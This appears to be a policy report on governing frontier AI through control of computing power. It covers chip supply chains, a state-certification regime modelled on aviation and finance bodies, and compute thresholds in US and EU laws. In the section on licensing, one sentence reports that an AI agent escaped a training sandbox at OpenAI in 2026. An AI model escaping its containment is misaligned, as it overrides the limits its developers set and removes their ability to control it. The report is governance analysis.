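# International institutions for frontier AI built on control of computing power: the main designs and their trade-offs

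## Why institutions could be built on computing power

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", used to train and run models. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international institutions that would use compute to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of these institutions would certify states or inspect data centres. Others would withhold chips from countries outside an agreement, pool chips in a joint project, or cap the amount of computing that may go into a single model. All of them rely on the fact that producing the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few firms make and which are hard to hide in such quantities.

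### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that specialises in doing enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs (descendants of graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives the 2022 release price of Nvidia's H100 as $34,000 and the power draw of a single chip at full load as about 1,000 watts. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, since each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

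Computing work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as addition, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as chips process vast amounts of data. A training run can last months and occupies a whole cluster of linked chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single copy needs much less hardware, perhaps a few dozen chips according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But companies run many copies of popular models at once, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to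 inference and half to research and training. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an institution that keeps chips from a reckless developer may also keep them from ordinary users in the same country.

The case that more training compute yields more capable models is mostly empirical. Researchers have found that as a model's size, data and training compute grow together, its error at predicting the next word falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the error by roughly the same proportion. These patterns are called scaling laws. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argued from the field's history that researchers kept trying to write their own knowledge into programs, and simple methods able to use more computing power kept overtaking those programs.

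Developers have been training frontier models with much more compute. GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Faster chips account for only 27% of the growth in training compute, according to an estimate cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS. Another 40% came from using more chips and 33% from longer training runs.

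Compute is a good guide to who could be building a frontier model, but a much rougher guide to what a given model can do. Scaling laws predict a model's error on its training task, although particular abilities can still appear suddenly. Careful work on data can also make up for smaller size. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights).

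A worked example gives a sense of scale. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size at which US rules of 2023 required developers to report, and a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their rated speed. Then:

- Each chip does 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.
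- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19), or about 2.9 million chip-days.
- To finish in 100 days, the developer needs some 29,000 chips.

At the H100's release price, those chips would cost about a billion dollars. They would draw 29 megawatts, and the whole site would draw roughly twice that. One chip alone would need almost 8,000 years to do the same work. Grok 4, the largest training run with a figure in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, that would require 145,000 chips running for 100 days.

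What counts as "large" also changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI could complete the 10^26 run in under two days if it could link them all together.

### What sets compute apart

People, data, algorithms and compute all go into a model, and in principle a government could try to regulate any of them. In 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for controls, which left the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue for targeting compute directly, naming four properties that make it governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

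Compute is detectable because it is bulky. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households, needs industrial cooling, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. Satellite images show most such sites but not what is running inside, and many large data centres hold ordinary servers. A determined state could also build underground, though at much higher cost.

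Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if only by unplugging it. A chip running one developer's work is also unavailable to everyone else. Ideas are harder to control. Once researchers publish an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and taking down the original does little to stop it from spreading. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

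Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the bandwidth between them. From those numbers and the length of a run, they can calculate the most training a site could have done, as in the example above. H100-equivalents are a rough measure, since they reflect a chip's peak speed and real performance depends on the workload. Talent is far harder to measure because citation counts favour older researchers and differ between fields. Civil liberties also limit what a state may do to control where people work and what they think about, and Sastry and colleagues believe they should.

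Sastry and colleagues graded each input on all four properties, and added the finished model for comparison:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

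The grades are judgements, and several are debatable. For example, a company that guards its training methods well may exclude others from them better than "low" implies. But the difference between compute and a finished model matters a great deal for institutional design. A trained model is a set of files, so someone who steals or downloads it can run a copy on a modest number of chips, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone cannot deal with the most severe risks, and that regulation must also cover development, which still requires a noticeable amount of hardware.

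Belfield, who also worked on the 2024 paper, finds the comparison with nuclear energy appealing for the same reasons, since in both cases a scarce physical input goes through a long, expensive process that outsiders can monitor. The comparison is weakest at the end of that process, because a trained model can be copied onto a hard drive, whereas each additional warhead requires more fissile material.

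### Who makes the chips and who has them

The fourth property is concentration, since a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips except Huawei's. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips as about 90%. To print the finest features onto silicon, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

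Three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Memory is now the tightest point in the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the bottleneck moved there in 2025 from packaging, the step in which TSMC joins memory and processor. It describes all three memory suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

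Apart from Huawei, these firms are based in the United States or in places that depend on its protection or cooperate closely with it. This gives the United States and its partners considerable leverage. It also gives China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, especially since US export controls cut it off from the best foreign chips. That supply chain is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

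Estimates of who holds the world's compute depend heavily on what one counts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that calls on middle-sized powers to build frontier models together, puts the shares at about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. It also gives totals of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries. The American and Chinese percentages match Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of known chip clusters, which covered only part of the total. The blueprint's three counts add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts global capacity at 17.1 million. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI's data, advises treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

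Newer estimates also show the United States ahead, but they differ on China's share. Customs records and domestic production data suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may have brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then, and the median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Negotiators of an agreement with numerical limits would first have to narrow this range.

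Companies, not governments, own most of the compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. The state where a chip is located, the company that owns it and the developer that uses it may therefore be three different parties, and an institution's founders have to decide which of them its rules should bind.

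### What an institution could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that control of compute can give a regulator. The first is visibility, or knowing who is developing what. A registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is would serve this purpose, as would requiring cloud companies to report very large jobs. A registry might become useful quickly, even if it recorded only new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace holds, roughly 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so such a registry would cover more than half of the world's stock within a year.

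Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. Governments could direct it to defensive or public-interest research, share it with poorer countries, put it into a joint project, or release less of it to slow the whole field down. Enforcement means using control of compute to get actors to follow rules. The simplest method is to stop supplying chips to a violator. More elaborate methods would build limits into the hardware, such as restricting how many chips can link together or requiring several parties to consent before a large run can start. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and a separate technical literature covers how one state could check another's compliance.

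Three tests help compare the designs: effectiveness, legitimacy and civilian benefit. An institution is effective if it prevents what its founders want it to prevent, such as a secret training run or the spread of a dangerous capability to more states. It must work against a capable government or company that wants to cheat, since careful firms would mostly comply anyway. It is legitimate if those it binds can accept it as fair, including states that own hardly any chips and had no part in designing the rules. According to Abecassis and colleagues, such states must already choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and falling behind without them. Civilian benefit is how much useful AI an institution preserves and spreads. It can preserve useful AI by leaving harmless research and everyday inference alone, and spread it by giving countries that do not build frontier models access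 to models, compute, skills or income.

These tests can conflict. Denying chips to every country outside a small club might be effective for a while, but the excluded countries would be unlikely to consider it fair, and their citizens would lose useful services. But controls can be narrower than this. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarising the 2024 paper, notes that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules limited to large data centres need not affect phones, laptops or a university's small cluster.

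Every design assumes that frontier AI will continue to need scarce chips in large clusters. Belfield says that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws began to fail, if electricity proved hard to concentrate, or if algorithms or distributed training improved enough. The boom in data centre construction suggests that developers still believe in scaling. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

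The assumption applies only to frontier models, however, and much of the danger may come from less advanced ones. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with less compute every year, so a model that takes 29,000 chips today may later take far fewer and fall below a fixed legal threshold. Distributed training would cause a different problem. If developers learned to train one model across many small, distant sites, inspectors could no longer rely on finding one enormous building, though developers might need just as many chips as before and suppliers could still refuse to sell them.

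## A body that certifies states (2023)

The earliest proposals relied on compute much less than later ones did. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identified useful jobs for an international body and grouped them into four possible institutions, though they had doubts about all four.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. They might fail to agree because research on the risks was still sparse, whereas the climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Without established science to rely on, government-nominated experts could end up defending their governments' interests. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less official panels might keep up with the field better.

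An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. But international standard-setting is slow, and states would need a reason to join. The organisation would also have to keep revising which AI needs oversight and which anyone may use, because a frontier model is outdated and widely available a year later.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that the market serves badly, as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. Ho and colleagues question whether lack of access is what holds these countries back, since many also lack the training, infrastructure and local businesses to use AI. A system powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous to spread. Finally, an AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give safety researchers plenty of compute and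 access to companies' models. Companies might refuse that access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the firms that most need them.

Ho and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join the Governance Organization by offering members AI technology or computing resources, or by refusing AI imports from countries that the organisation has not certified. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a regime built around certification.

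### How certification would work

The regime centres on a new International AI Organization (IAIO), and it would run in five steps:

1. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and academics. It begins with threats to public safety from frontier models, where states' interests overlap most.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, for example by licensing large training runs and data centres, and its own regulator applies them.
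3. IAIO auditors examine the state. They check that its laws match the standards and that its regulator can reliably enforce them.
4. If the state passes, the IAIO certifies it. Individual companies get no certificate.
5. Other members' laws bar imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state. Members may also refuse to sell such a state AI inputs, chips above all.

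Even a careful company would lose its foreign customers if its country were uncertified, so it would have a strong reason to lobby its government for better regulation.

Trager and colleagues add a tougher option, in which the IAIO could refuse to certify any state that has not written the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to others. With the restrictions already in law, punishment happens by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite a review of international treaties which found that those with trade provisions were more likely to have their intended effects. However, fewer states might join such an agreement at the start.

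Certification could work without control of compute, but members could withhold chips from uncertified states. If the IAIO kept a chip registry, as Trager and colleagues suggest it might, auditors could also see whether a national regulator had overlooked a large data centre.

### The precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments, which in turn oversee airlines. Its auditors work through a standard set of questions about a state's aviation laws, staff, licensing and surveillance. The state's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out these checks in 187 of its 193 member states. If a regulator lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern"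 and gives all its members the details.

Individual states impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts countries that fall short of ICAO standards in "Category 2". According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from such a country may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer watch but may not expand them. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not start, unless they lease aircraft from a properly supervised carrier.

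Thailand overhauled its aviation oversight under this kind of pressure. In June 2015, after its regulator missed a deadline to fix serious problems, ICAO put a red flag against the country. Thai airlines could then not add international routes, according to *Thai airline shares jump as UN agency lifts 'red flag'* (*Oman Observer*, 2017). The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 the same year. That October, the government split up its Department of Civil Aviation and gave regulation to a new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). CAAT says it amended the main regulations, recruited and trained technical staff, and made every Thai airline that flew abroad apply for certification again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. Thailand's score rose from 34% in 2015 to 65% about four years later.

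It is hard to believe that Thailand would have done all this anyway. But the repair was slow and incomplete. ICAO's auditors had recorded 572 findings in 2015, and 463 of them were still unresolved when ICAO removed its flag. The FAA restored Thailand's top rating only in April 2025, as Reuters reported in *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). AI would leave less time for repairs, because at fivefold growth a year, the compute in a frontier training run would increase almost fortyfold in the 27 months that Thailand took to clear its flag.

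In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) also audits states but cannot punish them, though other countries' ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, looks more closely at results. Its reviewers assess both a country's laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. Countries with weak controls go on a public "grey list" while they fix them. The worst cases go on a high-risk list, and FATF (2025) urges all countries to apply extra checks to dealings with those countries. South Africa and Nigeria joined the grey list in 2023 and left it in October 2025, after their governments stepped up efforts against money laundering, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa, Nigeria Exit Watchdog's Dirty Money List* (2025).

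These bodies change what governments do, but their effect on the underlying problem is less certain. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement.

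AI is also harder to stop at a border. Airport officials can tell which country licensed an aircraft, but customs officers cannot see which model wrote a product's code. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, but point to emerging methods for recording a digital file's origin and history. Banks see most financial transactions and can report them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company training AI on its own chips goes through no such intermediary.

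### Why certify states, and why leave out the military

Inspecting a frontier developer properly may require access to its algorithms, data methods and training settings. If international inspectors did this, staff from rival states would learn these details. Some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in this way to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, only a company's home regulator inspects the company, and the IAIO examines the regulator. Trager and colleagues call this a "firewall".

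Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To choose a sensible compute threshold, for example, the IAIO would need to know how much developers can currently achieve with a given amount of compute. It could limit such information to a few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with intelligence reports, or adopt a standard that a leading state recommends without explaining why. Trager and colleagues admit that an unexplained standard would persuade fewer people.

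A more serious drawback of relying on national regulators is that the auditors must trust them. An audit can reveal that a regulator lacks staff or legal powers, but it is much less likely to reveal that a competent regulator has agreed to ignore one favoured company.

The regime covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They started with civilian AI because most of the technology was civilian and agreement looked possible. US companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government, and all the leading AI states were already discussing civilian rules. Arms control tends to be slow and often fails, so they saw no reason to delay civilian regulation for it. They also hoped that monitoring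 methods from the civilian regime would later be useful for military agreements.

The exclusion leaves a large gap because it depends on who runs a project, not on what the model can do. A government could move a training run into its defence ministry, with the same engineers and chips, and keep its certificate. National laws have the same gap. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes similar exemptions across its sample. Rules for military AI are often unpublished, so when a country has published none, outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

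### Objections and replies

Many states may be unable to regulate AI well. Even in aviation, which states have regulated for decades, ICAO put the average state's score at only 68% at the end of 2024. States scored lowest on resolving safety problems, at 57%, followed by surveillance and qualified staff, at 63% each. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies directly for any state that asks, leaving punishment to that state. This would help small countries with honest governments, but a government that wanted to shelter a reckless developer would not ask for monitoring.

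Companies might also capture the IAIO, since a handful of them have most of the expertise needed to write standards. Both 2023 papers had industry co-authors, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI in one case and Microsoft in the other. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. Equal votes would protect the IAIO less if only the companies understood the issues.

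A related complaint is that a few rich states would write rules for the rest. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists dominance by technologically advanced countries as a gap in AI governance and recommends transparent decision-making, with the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a model. But leading states may not join unless they get extra influence. Trager and colleagues would therefore reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and give other states seats as well. FATF's experience suggests that resentment would remain. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows 22 jurisdictions on FATF's June grey list, including Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen as well as Kuwait and Monaco, but no G7 country.

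Import bans could break trade law, which forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries. Trager and colleagues think that well-designed bans would survive a challenge, because WTO agreements allow measures that protect life, health or essential security and favour rules based on international standards. A WTO panel would still ask how much a ban contributes to safety and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, and the answers depend on details that nobody has worked out. The exceptions also usually concern the final product. A ban based on where a model was trained would need them to cover how a company made the product, and it is debatable whether they do.

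Retaliation is probably the hardest problem, and Trager and colleagues say the least about it, though they do warn that if a key state left, others might follow until little of the regime remained. An excluded country with a large market could shut out members' products in return. Thailand, South Africa and Nigeria could not have done comparable damage to the countries pressing them, but the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI compute, could. Both want to sell AI abroad, which gives them some reason to stay certified. But if refusing either of them a certificate would do other members too much damage, the regime would have little power over the two states that matter most.

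### Results on the three tests

Certification looks promising for middling states that have let their rules lag but want foreign customers or chips. It could also discourage companies from moving to wherever oversight is lightest. It would do little about a secret government project or a great power that preferred to leave the scheme.

The design's best feature is its legitimacy. States keep their own laws and regulators, and a government that fails an audit can find out what it has to fix. The IAIO would lose much of this advantage if its penalties fell mainly on countries with little power, as those of FATF's grey list do.

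The design would preserve most of the civilian benefit of AI, since the rules concern frontier models and one set of standards is cheaper for exporters to meet than dozens. People in uncertified countries would lose foreign customers, and perhaps chips, because of their regulator's failings. Trager and colleagues also want poorer states to share in the benefits of AI, but they leave this to the IAIO or a separate organisation and do not explain how it would be done.

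## National thresholds and licences for large training runs (2023–2026)

A body like the IAIO audits national regulators, so it can only work if those regulators have rules to enforce. Governments began to write such rules in 2023. Many use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. So far these duties mostly concern disclosure. No law in the United States or the European Union requires companies to get permission before training a model, although several proposals would.

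### What the laws require

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training runs. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) explains that companies planning runs above it had to report their training and deployment plans to the federal government. Cloud providers also had to check who their customers were, so that officials could see whether foreign developers were training models in American data centres. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, Biden could introduce this one quickly, and President Trump could revoke it just as quickly in January 2025.

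The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

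New York's RAISE Act is similar but adds a register of large developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public will not be able to obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

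| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety framework and model reports, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
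| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Register, publish safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

Federal measures in 2026 have been mostly voluntary. An executive order in June set up voluntary clearance of models before release (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. But by 4 November Congress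 had passed no general law on private AI systems (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). Even without such a law, federal officials restricted or delayed access to new models twice in summer 2026, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

An international body would have to reconcile the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, as well as differences in how the laws count compute and how quickly developers must report incidents. The AI Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from). California's law mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training, but not synthetic data. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 for synthetic data would therefore pass 10^26 by the European method but not by the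 Californian one. California normally allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows three.

### From notification to permission

A duty to notify requires a company to tell officials that it plans a large training run or has completed one. A duty to report requires it to give them test results, security arrangements or details of accidents. Neither duty lets officials stop anything. A licensing system would let them stop a run before it started, and release approval would let them keep a finished model off the market. The American state laws require only notification and reporting. The EU goes somewhat further, as the Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model already on sale.

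Belfield describes how four duties like those in the 2023 order could gradually become stricter:

1. Companies start by notifying the government of planned runs. Later they submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. It would cover the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Eventually companies might need a regulator's approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.
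2. Companies start by describing how they protect a model's weights from theft. Later the government sets minimum levels of security. The research institute RAND has defined five, SL1 to SL5. In 2024 no company had reached SL3, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To resist the most capable states, companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies.
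3. Companies start by reporting large data centres and large jobs for foreign cloud customers. Later, auditors receive continuous, anonymised reports on which chips are in use, and inspectors check that nobody has tampered with the hardware. If they find a large run that the company kept secret, the government can halt it.
4. Companies start by sharing the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent testers examine the model during and after training, and a regulator decides whether the company may release it. If the results are poor, the regulator can demand more tests, better safeguards or further training.

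Belfield would make access to chips depend on compliance, so a company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run.

The argument for approving a training run in advance is that a model may be stolen, or misbehave inside the company, before it is released. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Approval at the point of release would have come too late to prevent the escape. But a regulator judging a run in advance has no model to test and would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models and on the developer's record, which seems a weak basis for refusing a project worth billions.

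The heads of the leading companies have focused on testing models before release, but they disagree about who should decide whether a model can be released. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make testing by a federal centre compulsory, but the centre could not block a release, and the company could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body that the industry funds and the government oversees. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory.

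Khan points out that OpenAI's plan depends on tests that do not exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. An agency with the power to refuse licences would need those tests even more, because it would have to justify each refusal to a company that could challenge it in court.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

Belfield starts from compute because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before a training run begins, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that most supporters of SB 1047 defended that threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

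Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The table assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of five. Both start at 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows how many H100s would be needed to reach the original capability, if they ran at 40% of rated speed for 100 days, as in the earlier example.

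| Years from now | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute for the original capability (FLOP) | Chips for the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,700 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

After four years, a capability that once required $1 billion worth of chips requires about $12 million worth. The compute needed to train a model with that capability falls below the EU's threshold early in the third year.

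A regulator has to decide what its threshold is for. It must raise the threshold fivefold a year to watch only the newest models, but cut it to a third each year to keep covering a particular dangerous ability. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few systems. A 2025 treaty proposal sets its limits far lower, at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The table also leaves out what happens after the main phase of training. In the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they use more compute to answer, but the thresholds ignore this inference compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the small version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company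 can also run hundreds of small models that work together.

Further training can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. In 2025, observers estimated that it used 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning, as many expected, a threshold that counts this compute will regain some accuracy, but it will still leave out the compute used for inference.

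### Repairs and a rule for firms

Supporters of thresholds reply that they are only a first filter, meant to select models for tests that should find the danger. The filter takes little effort to apply, works before training, and exempts almost all other developers. New capabilities also tend to appear first in the largest models. In the example above, regulators would have about two years to study a dangerous ability and prepare defences before it appeared in models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. This is a good argument if governments do test the largest models and act on the results, but testing those models does not control the smaller ones that come later.

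Regular revision would help, but it is slow. In the United States, an agency that changes a binding rule must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. If that took two years, the largest runs would grow 25-fold in the meantime, on the assumptions above. The EU has some flexibility because the Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it based on the model's capabilities and reach.

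Capability tests could also replace the threshold altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to look. They prefer to regulate large developers as firms, the way American law regulates many banks and insurers. In their example, the duties would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

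Such a rule would cover risks that do not come from any single model, such as a stolen training method, sabotage by an employee or two models that are dangerous only in combination. Lawmakers would also have to update it less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. California and New York already combine the approaches by applying their heaviest duties only to companies that train models above 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million.

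A rule for firms looks like the better design for the largest developers. But like a high compute threshold, it would miss a company that spends $12 million on chips, because that is far below the limit. It would also suit an international institution less well, because research spending is easier to disguise than chips, which inspectors can count, and a government project may not be a company at all. A limit on the total compute a developer controls might avoid some of these problems, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do allow for a trigger based on compute spending.

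### Perplexity as a rival measure

In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify, which would require something to measure.

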